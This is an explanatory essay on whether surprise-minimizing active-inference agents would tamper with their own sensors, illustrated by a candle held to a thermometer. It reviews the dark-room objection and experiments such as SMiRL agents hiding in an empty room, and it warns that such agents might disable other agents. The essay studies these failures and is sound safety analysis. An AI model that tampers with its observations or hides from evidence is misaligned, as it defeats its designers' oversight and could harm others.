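# Whether surprise-minimizing agents would tamper with their own sensory evidence

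## What a surprise-minimizing agent is, and what counts as tampering

A surprise-minimizing agent perceives and acts so that its sensory inputs stay close to what its model of the world predicts. Suppose such an agent expects its room to be warm, but its thermometer reads "cold". The agent can light a fire, hold a candle to the thermometer, or stop trusting the thermometer and go on expecting warmth. All three reduce the mismatch between the expected and received readings, but only the fire heats the room.

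Surprise-minimizing agents come from active inference, a theory that says perception and action both serve to minimize one quantity, free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed its underlying principle to explain living things and their brains, and others have since built artificial agents based on it. If such an agent only tries to match its predictions to its input, it is not obvious why it would gather firewood rather than tamper with that input. People who work on reward-maximizing agents have a similar worry, called wireheading, that an agent able to control its reward signal directly has no need to do what the reward is supposed to measure.

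### Surprisal and free energy

The agent has access only to the reading, not to the temperature of the room. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) introduces the theory with nearly the same case, in which a sensation of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state that causes it. The agent's generative model links the two through a joint probability distribution p(o, s) over observations o and hidden states s. It consists of a prior p(s), which gives the probability of each state before any reading, and a likelihood p(o|s), which gives the probability of each reading in each state.

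Some numbers help here. Let the agent's prior put 0.9 on a warm room and 0.1 on a cold one, and let the agent take the thermometer to be right nine times in ten, whichever room it is in. The probability of the reading "cold" is then

p("cold") = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

and the probability of "warm" is 0.82. The probability that a model gives to the observation actually received is the model evidence. Surprisal is its negative logarithm, −ln p(o), which comes to 1.71 for "cold" and 0.20 for "warm". High evidence and low surprisal are therefore the same thing. (This is the "surprise" in "surprise-minimizing". As Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, point out, the word has caused much confusion, because the quantity is distinct from the feeling.)

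The 0.9 probability the agent assigns to a warm room is partly a forecast and partly a goal. Active inference writes goals into the model as high prior probabilities, called prior preferences. Da Costa and colleagues call this an optimism bias. The agent may change its belief about tonight's room as evidence comes in, but its prior expectation of warmth stays fixed, and it scores each new reading against the same probabilities, 0.82 and 0.18.

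With two rooms and two readings, p(o) takes one line of arithmetic. In a realistic model the agent would have to sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, which is intractable. So it works with a quantity that it can compute. It holds an approximate belief q(s) about the hidden state, and its free energy is

F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The first term is complexity: how far the belief has moved from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive when they differ. The second is accuracy, the log probability of the reading averaged over the belief. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. The same expression rearranges into

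F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

and since the divergence is never negative, F ≥ −ln p(o). Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, and it equals surprisal when the belief is the exact Bayesian posterior, p(s|o).

Here is what happens when the thermometer reads "cold" and the agent tries out three beliefs:

| Probability the agent gives to a cold room | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
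| 0.1 (the prior, unrevised) | 0 | −2.08 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 (the exact posterior) | 0.51 | −1.20 | 1.71 |
| 1.0 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.41 |

Ignoring the reading costs accuracy, and overreacting to it costs complexity. The best belief is an even split.

### Revising the belief or changing the input

Free energy cannot fall below 1.71, the surprisal of the reading, whatever the agent believes. In this framework, perception closes the gap between free energy and surprisal, but surprisal stays the same as long as the reading does. To lower it, the agent has to act. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, give the example of a person with a body temperature of 39.8 °C. Someone who adapted by coming to expect that temperature would not live long. The person should go to a doctor instead.

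Accounts of active inference differ on what action changes. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, action lowers free energy by changing the world to fit the goal. For Buckley and colleagues, the organism looks for actions that bring its sensory data into line with its model. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats action as fulfilling the agent's predictions about its own sensations. These descriptions usually cover the same actions, because the ordinary way to get a warm reading is to warm the room. But holding a candle to the thermometer fits only the second and third. The formula for F matches the wording about inputs better, because it contains the reading o and a belief about s, but not the true state of the room.

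Bruineberg and colleagues would object that this ignores the purpose of minimizing surprise, which is to stay alive. They use a separate term, embodied surprisal, for the improbability of a bodily state given the conditions under which that kind of animal survives. A human body at 10 °C has high embodied surprisal whatever a thermometer shows, and holding a candle under the bulb will not lower it. That seems right, but on their own account an organism cannot evaluate embodied surprisal, because it does not know the relevant distribution. It minimizes free energy instead, so tampering becomes possible wherever free energy can fall without embodied surprisal also falling.

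### Self-evidencing and the evidentiary boundary

Philosophers call what these agents do self-evidencing. The term goes back to the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who in 1965 applied it to explanations whose only available support includes the event they explain. Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), illustrates it with a footprint. You see a footprint in the snow one morning and conclude that a burglar has been about. The burglar explains the footprint, which is your evidence for the burglar. This reasoning is circular but harmless, and people use it all the time.

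It stops being harmless when somebody doubts the evidence. If a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, you need independent evidence of a burglar, such as a broken lock. Your belief in the burglar can't answer the neighbour, because it came from the footprint.

Hohwy claims that the whole brain works like the person at the window. It minimizes prediction error, the difference between predicted and actual sensory input, and evidence for its model accumulates as long as the model keeps explaining the input. Action is part of the same process, as when someone who already suspects a burglar walks to the window to look for footprints. Hohwy's hoaxers are other people, whereas an agent that holds a candle to its own thermometer is like a householder who plants the footprints.

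Hohwy derives what he calls an evidentiary boundary from this circle. The evidence and the hypotheses that explain it lie on one side, and the causes of the evidence lie on the other, where the agent can only infer them. Ideally the agent would compare its picture of the world with the world itself, but it can only compare predicted input with received input. The agent in the cold room may be able to check one doubtful instrument against its other senses, for example by noticing that it is shivering or that there is frost on the glass, but it has nothing independent to check its entire sensory input against. Hohwy accepts the sceptical consequence that a brain of this kind cannot rule out that a deceiving scientist produces all of its inputs. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) he argues that this scepticism remains even when action has its full role in the theory.

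But he also offers the reassurance that the prediction error is feedback from the world, so the truth supervises the system directly. This holds as long as the inputs depend on the world, and an agent with a candle removes that dependence.

Hohwy's book *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026) extends the idea from brains to agents, and from perception to decision-making, value and the self. On this view, to be an agent is to actively seek sensory evidence for one's own model of oneself and the world. Technically, this still means maximizing model evidence by minimizing free energy. In the introductory chapter, Hohwy describes the agent's condition as "profound epistemic solitude" combined with causal embedding in the world. The agent is part of the causal order but knows it only through its own trial and error. He concedes that self-evidencing might look perniciously circular, but answers that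 accurate representation is compatible with a process that is partly pragmatic and self-serving. He may be right, but this leaves open what happens when accuracy and self-service conflict, as they do in the candle example.

Not everyone accepts the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues apply the free energy principle to the whole system of animal and environment, and reject the view that the brain is cut off from the world and tests hypotheses about it. In *A Drive to Survive*, Kathryn Nave denies that the principle can help us understand what kind of beings we are. These disputes are about organisms, whereas an artificial agent whose program compares a predicted reading with a received one has the boundary by construction.

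### The observation kernel and honest actions

To say what the candle does wrong, we have to describe the world as well as the agent's model. The world is usually described as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o|s′, a). The function O, called the observation kernel, describes how the thermometer actually behaves, while the likelihood p(o|s) in the agent's model describes how the agent assumes it behaves.

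The kernel has the action in it as well as the state, and this is where tampering enters. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, single out the actions for which the action drops out:

O(o|s′, a) = O(o|s′)

Africa and Ting call these actions task-focused. This report calls them honest, meaning that they change what the agent observes only by changing the state. Under the strict definition, an action is tampering if it improves the agent's observations by changing the kernel.

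| Action | Room afterwards | Chance of "warm" if the room is warm | Chance of "warm" if the room is cold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | unchanged | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Light a fire | warm | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hold a candle to the thermometer | unchanged | 1 | 1 |

The fire leaves the last two columns as they were. The candle overwrites them.

This is clean, but it is wrong at both edges. It catches too much, because many innocent actions affect observations without affecting the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) has a robot with a "checkmail" action: it leaves the world as it was and produces an observation that depends, if the robot is in the mailroom, on whether there is mail. Looking at a thermometer is an action of the same type. Its kernel differs from that of not looking, and nobody would call it tampering. (The clause about improving one's observations does not fully exclude such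 cases, since an agent may look because it expects good news.)

The strict definition can also miss cases of tampering if the state includes enough detail. If s includes the temperature of the few cubic centimetres of air around the bulb, then the candle changes the state, the thermometer correctly registers hot air, and the action doesn't count as tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with a camera. An agent that puts a picture in front of the lens has not changed the relation between the camera and the full state of the world, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

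Their remedy is to consider how the observation relates to the *task-relevant* features of the state, and to allow that relation an intended range of variation. Turning one's head changes what one sees but keeps the relation within that range, while the picture in front of the lens puts it outside. In the thermometer example, the relevant feature is the temperature of the room, and the candle breaks the relation between that temperature and the reading.

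I think this repair has a drawback, because somebody has to decide which features matter and which range is intended.

For an artificial agent, the designer can decide what a sensor is supposed to measure. An organism has no designer, so the nearest substitute for that decision is the hidden state that the organism's own model treats as the cause of the reading. This standard is weaker because an agent could revise its model until the thermometer counted as measuring the air around the bulb.

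### Avoiding, replacing and down-weighting

An agent can improve its evidence without improving the world in several ways, and the strict definition does not treat them alike.

The agent can avoid inputs. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind*, a blog post defending the theory, opens with the objection people raise first, that the best way to minimize surprise about sensory input is to have no input. If the agent moves somewhere with little to sense, it changes the state (its own location), and its observations change as a result. The strict definition counts this as honest, even though it looks evasive. If the agent stays where it is and covers the dial, it changes the kernel, and this counts as tampering if the agent prefers a blank to "cold".

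The agent can also replace its inputs, as it does with the candle, which clearly fits the strict definition of tampering. The extreme case is Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite everything it is about to receive.

Covering the dial and heating the bulb both interfere with observation, as defined in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024). The paper is about an AI assistant that might obstruct a human's view, but its definition also applies here. An action interferes with observation if some other action has the same effect on the world and yields a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if a person who did not know the state could produce the second from the first, but not the first from the second. Anyone can turn an accurate reading into a blank or a constant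 "warm", but no one can recover the reading from either without knowing the temperature.

Replacement, such as swapping the labels on the dial, need not destroy information. In a cold room the altered thermometer reads "warm" nine times in ten, which is what the agent wants, and an agent that remembers the swap can still recover everything the old dial would have shown. A desire for information therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid using the candle, but no reason to avoid swapping the labels.

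Down-weighting instead changes the agent's own likelihood and leaves the kernel as it was, so the dial still shows "cold". If the agent comes to regard the thermometer as no better than a coin toss, the probability it assigns to "cold" rises from 0.18 to 0.5, the surprisal of that reading drops from 1.71 to 0.69, and the agent can keep its 0.9 probability that the room is warm. But the surprisal of any later "warm" reading rises from 0.20 to 0.69. In models with continuous quantities, the corresponding weight is precision, the inverse of the variance that the agent assigns to a signal.

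Down-weighting therefore falls outside the strict definition, and counts as tampering only in a wider sense that includes how the agent weights its observations. Even then, it is often good statistics. As Hohwy notes, a large error on a noisy signal need not mean that the model is bad. An agent should trust its thermometer less if it has evidence that the thermometer is broken, but trusting it less because it reads "cold" is suspect.

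### Why surprisal cannot tell the fire from the candle

If the agent lights the fire and the dial moves to "warm", the surprisal is 0.20. If it uses the candle instead and the dial moves to "warm", the surprisal is also 0.20, because −ln p(o) depends only on the reading and the model, which are the same in both cases.

On average, the candle even produces less surprisal than the fire. When the fire has certainly warmed the room, the thermometer still errs one time in ten, so the expected surprisal is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1.71, or about 0.35. With the candle, the surprisal is always 0.20, because the candle removes both the thermometer's noise and its dependence on the room.

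These figures don't establish that the agent would pick the candle, because they apply to single readings, and an agent that chooses between actions needs a score for plans. Active inference usually uses expected free energy, which adds the value of expected information to the expected fit with preferences. Even this is open to dispute, since *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* solves the problem of inferring an agent's future sensations without it. Two agents that "minimize surprise" may therefore rank the fire and the candle differently.

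What the agent knows also matters. It can choose the candle for its effect on the dial only if its model includes that effect. It then also knows that the resulting "warm" reading carries no information about the room, so its probability for a cold room stays at 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove a similar result for their human and assistant: a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs under interference, but is less certain. A human who reads 37 degrees and assumes that it is 37 degrees is at risk of being misled. An agent whose model left out the candle would make the same mistake, putting 0.9 on a warm room after seeing the dial, but it could discover the trick only by accident or by trial and error. For an agent that understands the candle, much depends on whether its prior preference is for a warm reading or a warm room.

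A candle burns down, and a cold room keeps producing other observations, such as cold hands and frosted windows, each with its own surprisal. For an agent that plans over many readings from many sensors, the fire therefore looks better than it did in the comparison above, unless the agent can rig the other sensors too.

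## Avoiding inputs: the dark-room objection and experiments with trained agents

An agent can escape a thermometer that reads "cold" by leaving the room. An agent that cares only about surprise seems to have a reason to go further and avoid all readings by finding a dark, silent room where nothing happens and no prediction fails. But animals play and explore, so critics conclude that surprise minimization cannot be what drives them. Engineers have tested the idea more directly by building surprise-minimizing agents and watching where they go. These agents did useful work in constantly changing environments that they could not look away from. In other environments, they tended to hide or stand still.

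### The reply that surprise depends on a model

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton sets out a dilemma. If the agent works from raw sensory data and estimates the probability of each sensation from its past frequency, it does best by blocking its senses or moving to the least stimulating place nearby. If it may interpret the data through any model, the dark room loses its appeal, but the theory starts to look true by definition, because any behaviour is unsurprising under some model.

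The physicist answers that the objection confuses the entropy of the observations, H(o), which measures how much they vary, with their average surprisal under the agent's model m, H(o | m). A dark room minimizes H(o), but H(o | m) is low there only if the model expects darkness.

The two can come far apart. Let a model give darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of nine daylight scenes a probability of 0.11:

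| Where the agent spends its time | Entropy of its inputs | Average surprisal under its model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the dark room | 0 | 4.61 |
| Outdoors, among the nine scenes in equal shares | 2.20 | 2.21 |

The dark room offers the steadier input and more than twice the surprisal, so this agent leaves.

Some animals would stay in the dark room. The physicist mentions troglophiles, species that evolved to live in caves, whose models do predict darkness. He says "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist" and adds that the tautology is deliberate. He compares it to natural selection, where the fit survive and survival shows that they were fit.

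The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in a book that a life in the dark would smooth out the sensory flow but be a biological dead end, so there must be more to perception and action than reducing surprise. In a review of another book, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, published under the same title, the reviewer replies that surprise is always relative to a specific model, and that models differ between species and between individuals.

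*The Problems with Prediction*, a survey of the debate, points to signals from inside the body as the source of an expectation of food and warmth. The brain predicts normal glucose, temperature and hydration, and an animal that sits in the dark soon departs from all three. The eyes respond to changing light, so they may carry an expectation of it too, and unbroken darkness could itself count as a surprise.

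This explains why an animal leaves the room, but not what it does afterwards. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates the question of why agents do not seek darkness from that of why they actively explore new states. An agent that expects its usual meals and walk will leave the dark room, but it may then repeat the same routine every day without exploring.

### Whether the reply explains too much

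In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) accept that an agent that predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms" will leave. They worry that the same kind of explanation applies too easily to everything else. People could be said to dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and to give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement accounts for all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any reward, such as talking to themselves when alone, Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this is either false or so elastic that it fits any behaviour. Sun and Firestone think the same is true of explanations based on self-prediction.

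They do not think that hunger settles the matter either, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut while his brain correctly predicts that he will get hungrier and hungrier and then die. His prediction error stays low, so it gives him no reason to get up. He would get up only if his model kept predicting "I am well fed" as the evidence against it mounted. But an agent can remove any mismatch between prediction and input by revising the prediction, which often takes less effort than finding food.

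People revise predictions such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty" when they learn that the water is unsafe, observe a religious fast, or go on hunger strike. A theorist who supposes that an agent can't revise such predictions could add an exception for each case, but would then be describing what people do rather than explaining it.

*The Problems with Prediction* reports a related challenge from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be an improbable state for her. The survey suggests that her deeper expectation of keeping herself fed and acquiring resources outweighs her expectation of poverty. This answer is plausible, but it also illustrates Sun and Firestone's complaint, because it adds the deeper expectation only once the counterexample makes it necessary.

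This complaint is about the theory as an account of human minds, and much of it doesn't apply to an artificial agent. The designer specifies the agent's expectations in advance, so anyone can work out what will surprise it and check what it does. The details of those expectations therefore matter a great deal.

### Precise expectations, curiosity and accurate models

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply in *Controlled Optimism* that an expectation's precision determines whether it behaves like a goal or a belief. An animal's body may keep expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine. Because this expectation is highly precise, the mismatch makes the animal forage instead of weakening the expectation. Less precise expectations are revised. For example, a child who sees herself as a math whiz changes her view of herself when she finds out that she is not that good at math. Some precise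 expectations are innate, while others come from habit, parents or peers. In a hunger striker, political expectations have temporarily become more precise than bodily ones. *Controlled Optimism* claims that once a theorist has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error, which makes the account testable.

One of their examples raises a difficulty that they do not discuss. People who confidently expect relief from a placebo feel less pain, and the effect extends to the spinal cord. Their prediction comes true because the pain signal changes, although the placebo has not healed anything. Precision can explain why an agent keeps expecting comfort, but it does not settle whether the agent will remove the cause of the discomfort or only the signal of it.

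Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) instead argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent needs to know its world to keep surprise low over a long future, and it cannot learn this from inside the dark room. It should therefore leave and explore, even though its prediction error will rise for a while. The information term in expected free energy captures the value of exploring. They concede that the approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail, and they regard the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable models, not as a hypothesis that a single result could refute.

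Sun and Firestone (2020) dispute both replies in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They argue that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what somebody wants. An optimistic prediction for an ascetic is a day of solitary meditation, but for someone else it may be a feast with friends. Calling predictions optimistic therefore brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. Against the appeal to curiosity, they ask over what period an agent minimizes its surprise, which could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. A terminally ill patient who takes a long-planned trip has few future predictions left to improve.

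They also raise the case of pessimistic predictions. Suppose you expect to drink too much tonight, so you bring less cash and ask your friends to watch how much you drink. If predictions drove action, your prediction would lead you to drink more, and the friends you had warned would encourage you.

This is hard to answer if every prediction works as a goal. An engineered agent can avoid the problem by keeping its forecasts separate from its fixed prior preferences, as the agent with the thermometer does, which restores something close to the old distinction between beliefs and desires.

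*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) explores the problem with a simulated agent and traces the paradox to the belief, common in traditional cognitive science, that agents should encode accurate models of the world. This diagnosis fits the table of scenes above. If the agent there had to keep its model accurate, then after enough time in the dark it would give darkness a probability near one and have no reason to move. The agent that leaves has a model that is wrong about its surroundings, and it acts until the model is right. However, an agent that doesn't aim for accuracy also has less reason to avoid false input that confirms its model.

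### Faked food and faked variety

An agent that expects a lively world will avoid a dark room, but it might accept a picture of a lively world. If the agent from the table saw only a photograph of one of its nine daylight scenes, its input would never change, so the entropy would be 0, as in the dark room. Its surprisal would be 2.21 at every moment, the same as outdoors. If its model made one scene slightly likelier than the others, a photograph of that scene would give it lower average surprisal than being outdoors.

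The reason lies in how average surprisal breaks down. If q(o) is the distribution of inputs that the agent actually receives, and p(o) is the one that its model expects, then

average surprisal = H(q) + D_KL[q ‖ p]

Outdoors, variety contributes 2.20 to the agent's sum and mismatch contributes 0.01, whereas with the photograph the whole 2.21 comes from mismatch. Minimizing the sum does not require the inputs to be as varied as the model predicts.

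A designer can improve on this by having the model predict whole sequences of scenes, which makes an unchanging view improbable. The agent would then need to show itself a film instead of a photograph. More detailed expectations require a more elaborate fake, but a good enough fake will meet any expectations about inputs.

The 2012 conversation contains an example of this kind, although the theorist uses it to make a different point. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, all of which minimize surprise but assign probabilities in different ways. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. One robot models the real world, including the rules of football. It recognizes the blob as a pink elephant in the middle of the pitch and flees. Another models only the texture of neighbouring pixels. It expects patterns, so it finds smooth pink improbable and wanders around the stadium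 until it reaches a back room with a tartan flag, which gives it the least surprising picture available.

The philosopher replies that selection would constrain such robots, since only those that behave suitably would survive and reproduce. The physicist adds that a designer could do the selecting. Selection by a designer helps as long as someone notices that the robot has stopped filming the match.

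Food works the same way. In their second paper, Sun and Firestone describe a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with a thermostat and an intravenous drip that supplies exactly the right balance of electrolytes. They write that the theory implies this room should be paradise, yet a person would probably not stay. The drip does sustain the occupant. If it were replaced with a device that made the body's glucose sensors report normal levels, the occupant's bodily expectations would still come true, but the occupant would starve. Evolution selects against this kind of error in animals, because those inclined to use such a device would leave few descendants, but not in a machine that draws its power from the mains and receives false readings about something else.

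### SMiRL, an agent rewarded for the familiar

The theorist in the 2012 conversation expected computer simulations to carry the debate forward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMIRL*, built an agent that comes close to the one in his dilemma, because it has no innate expectations and judges every state by its own history. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent carries a probability density p_θ(s), with adjustable parameters θ, which it fits to the states it has visited so far. The method assumes that the agent sees the full state of its world, so s is both the state and the observation. Each time step goes as follows:

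1. The agent chooses an action on the basis of the current state, the current parameters θ_t of its density, and the time t.
2. The world moves to a new state s_{t+1}.
3. The agent receives the reward r_t = log p_θt(s_{t+1}), which is minus the surprisal of the new state.
4. The agent adds the new state to its history and refits the density by maximum likelihood.

The history restarts with each episode. Between batches of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to earn more of this reward. The same state earns different rewards after different histories, so the policy needs the density's parameters as an input, and the agent can plan for what it will come to expect. It can accept some unfamiliar states now if they lead to a long run of familiar ones. Over an episode, the total surprisal is an upper bound on the summed entropy of the states, much as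 free energy is an upper bound on surprisal.

Suppose a SMiRL agent has taken ten thermometer readings, eight of them "cold". Another "cold" reading would give it a reward of ln 0.8, or −0.22, while a "warm" reading would give it ln 0.2, or −1.61. The agent therefore has a reason to keep a cold room cold. It resembles Bruineberg and colleagues' feverish person who adapts to the fever instead of seeing a doctor.

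Berseth and colleagues tested the SMiRL agent in environments where it could not avoid surprise by finding a corner and staying there. In Tetris, new pieces keep falling, and the board fills with new patterns unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, doing about as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Two novelty-seeking agents, trained for comparison, built increasingly varied patterns of blocks and played worse over time.

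In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs thrown by enemies. The researchers also trained it to control a simulated humanoid robot. In one setting the robot started out sliding towards a cliff, and it learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. It also learned to stay on a pedestal while random forces and thrown objects hit it, and to jump forward on a treadmill that carried it backwards at one metre per second. SMiRL reduced falls in all three settings, whereas the novelty seekers learned to jump off the cliff and the pedestal. On the treadmill, SMiRL alone did not find a good walking gait, but it improved when the researchers added a bonus for novelty.

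SMiRL needed the same kind of help in HauntedHouse, a maze where enemies chase the agent. On the far side is a quiet, safe room that nothing else can enter, behind doors whose positions change every episode. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. With a bonus for seldom-visited states, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. Retreating to a quiet room was sensible in this maze, though such behaviour is absurd according to the dark-room objection.

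Berseth and colleagues attribute their successes to the instability of these worlds. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states that three agents visited in each game: SMiRL, a novelty seeker called RND, and an agent that acts at random. A world is unstable if the random agent's entropy is about as high as RND's and SMiRL's is far lower.

| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
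| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doom: DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom: TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The more negative the sum, the less stable the game. The first three rows are games that Berseth and colleagues chose for their experiments, and the other six are Atari games. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games because most lack a clear negative gap. Low entropy is not in itself a sign of skill, since, as they point out, a surprise minimizer may reach it trivially in a stable world. In Gravitar, for example, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 26.5, but the novelty seeker raised it by even more.

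They also found an easy way to give the agent a goal. When they started its history with a few chosen Tetris boards, such as a box or a checkerboard pattern, the boards acted as a prior preference and the agent set about building them.

The SMiRL paper suggests, as a direction for future work, that surprise minimization might compensate for badly specified rewards by discouraging unusual behaviour that the designer probably did not intend. This could also discourage tampering, which is usually unusual, but it might not stop an agent that looks ahead. The agent in HauntedHouse accepted early surprise in return for later calm. An agent with similar foresight could accept the surprise of holding a candle to a thermometer once in return for a long series of identical readings.

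### Hiding in the empty room

A Tetris player sees the whole board and cannot look away from it, but most agents see only part of their world. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), including several of SMiRL's developers, built a small world called TwoRoom to study this case in *Information is Power*. The left room is empty. In the right room, coloured particles drift about until the agent "tags" them, which stops them permanently. The larger version measures 15 by 15 cells and has five particles, and the agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it, a ninth of the world.

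In this setting SMiRL fits its density to what the agent sees. In the empty room every view is like the last, so the surprisal falls towards zero. It would also fall towards zero in the busy room once the agent had tagged every particle, but that takes more work and exposes the agent to many unfamiliar views first. Once its view stops changing, the agent gets the same reward whether or not particles are still moving out of sight.

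The trained SMiRL agent frequently hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. Rhinehart and colleagues evaluated each method after 5 million steps of training, with 50 test runs for each of three random seeds. They measured what share of the particles the agent had stopped, what share it could see, and how much the particles' positions varied. SMiRL's final policy stopped only a small share of the particles and saw only a small share.

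They then tried rewards based on the agent's beliefs about hidden states. In IC2 (intrinsic control via information capture), the agent learns a model that tracks things outside its field of view, and it aims to lower the entropy of its beliefs, pooled over a whole episode. An unseen particle that is equally likely to be in any of 100 cells adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the entropy of the agent's belief even if the agent walks into the next room, while a tagged particle adds nothing. The IC2 agent went looking for the particles and stopped them.

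An agent rewarded only for gaining information about the hidden state found the particles and watched them but did not stop them, because only a moving particle keeps supplying information.

The evidence for IC2 comes more from these runs than from its formula. The reward is −D_KL[q_t ‖ q̄], where q_t is the current belief and q̄ is the average of the beliefs so far in the episode. This reward is highest when the belief never changes, even if it is vague, and an agent that stayed in the empty room might hold such a belief. The method also depends on what the model has learned. Rhinehart and colleagues train a separate exploration policy to collect experience for the model, because an agent whose model included no moving objects could choose not to move.

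A reward based on beliefs did not always prevent avoidance either. In another Doom scenario, the agent stands in the centre of a circular arena and can only turn and shoot as monsters close in. One variant of the agent received SMiRL's reward for its beliefs instead of its views. It tended to shoot the monsters it saw first, then turn left and right over the area it had just cleared, to see as few of the others as possible.

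Rhinehart and colleagues also identify the theoretical assumption that fails in such cases. Friston and his co-authors had argued that the entropy of sensory observations bounds the entropy of the world's hidden states, so an agent with predictable observations must live in a predictable world. The proof assumes a diffeomorphism between states and observations, a smooth mapping that can also be reversed. An agent with a limited view has no such mapping, because every arrangement of the particles looks the same from the empty room. Holding a candle under the thermometer also breaks the mapping, because the thermometer then reads warm even if the room is cold.

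Hiding is still not tampering by the strict definition, because the agent only changes its own position. But it comes close to what Emmons and colleagues call interference. Standing in the busy room without tagging anything would have had the same effect on the particles and given the agent more information about them. Neither choice would have helped someone who wanted the particles stopped.

The agents that observed and controlled their environment are not obviously safe either. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with such rewards would probably learn to trap or disable one another, since that would end their uncertainty about what the others will do. An agent near living things might learn to trap or destroy them. These actions would not count as tampering under the strict definition.

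### Agents that switch goals or learn their own

If minimizing surprise suits unstable worlds and seeking it suits stable ones, an agent could try to find out which kind it is in. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that chooses between the two goals at the start of each episode. They first confirmed that each goal fails in the wrong setting. In a static maze, the surprise minimizer learned to stand in place, while the surprise maximizer learned to reach the exit. In a world of randomly moving butterflies, the results were reversed. The minimizer caught butterflies, which stopped their movement, and the maximizer avoided them.

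The adaptive agent treats the choice as a two-armed bandit problem, which means that it tries both options and gradually favours the one that pays better. After each episode the chosen goal receives the score

f = |H_agent − H_random| / H_random

where H_agent is the entropy of the states that the agent visited and H_random is the entropy for an agent that acts at random. A high score means that the agent made a large difference to the variety of its states, in either direction.

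The adaptive agent chose to maximize surprise in the maze and minimize it in Tetris, and did well at both. On a 32 by 32 map, it chose to minimize surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a crowded 10 by 10 map, where even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, it chose to maximize surprise, which leads to avoiding them. The score measures control over entropy, which may not match what a designer wants. In the Atari game Freeway, where the agents saw only images, the pure minimizer scored zero and the adaptive agent did slightly better than the pure maximizer.

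Switching goals gets the agent out of the dark room, but it would not stop the agent from tampering with its own inputs if it could. If the agent could blank out everything it sees, H_agent would fall to 0 and f would be 1, the highest score that any reduction in entropy can earn. Only an agent that more than doubled the random agent's entropy could score higher, and the easiest way to do that might be to fill the screen with static. Novelty-seeking agents already get stuck watching random noise that they can never learn to predict, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

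In active inference, a designer usually fixes the agent's prior preference. Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, add a "self-prior", a density that the agent learns from its own past sensations across several senses. They divide preferred observations into those that matter for survival and those that can vary harmlessly, such as the pattern of touch on an arm, and apply the self-prior only to the harmless ones. The agent plans using expected free energy, so it also seeks information, but the self-prior gives it a constant reason to return its sensations to what they usually are.

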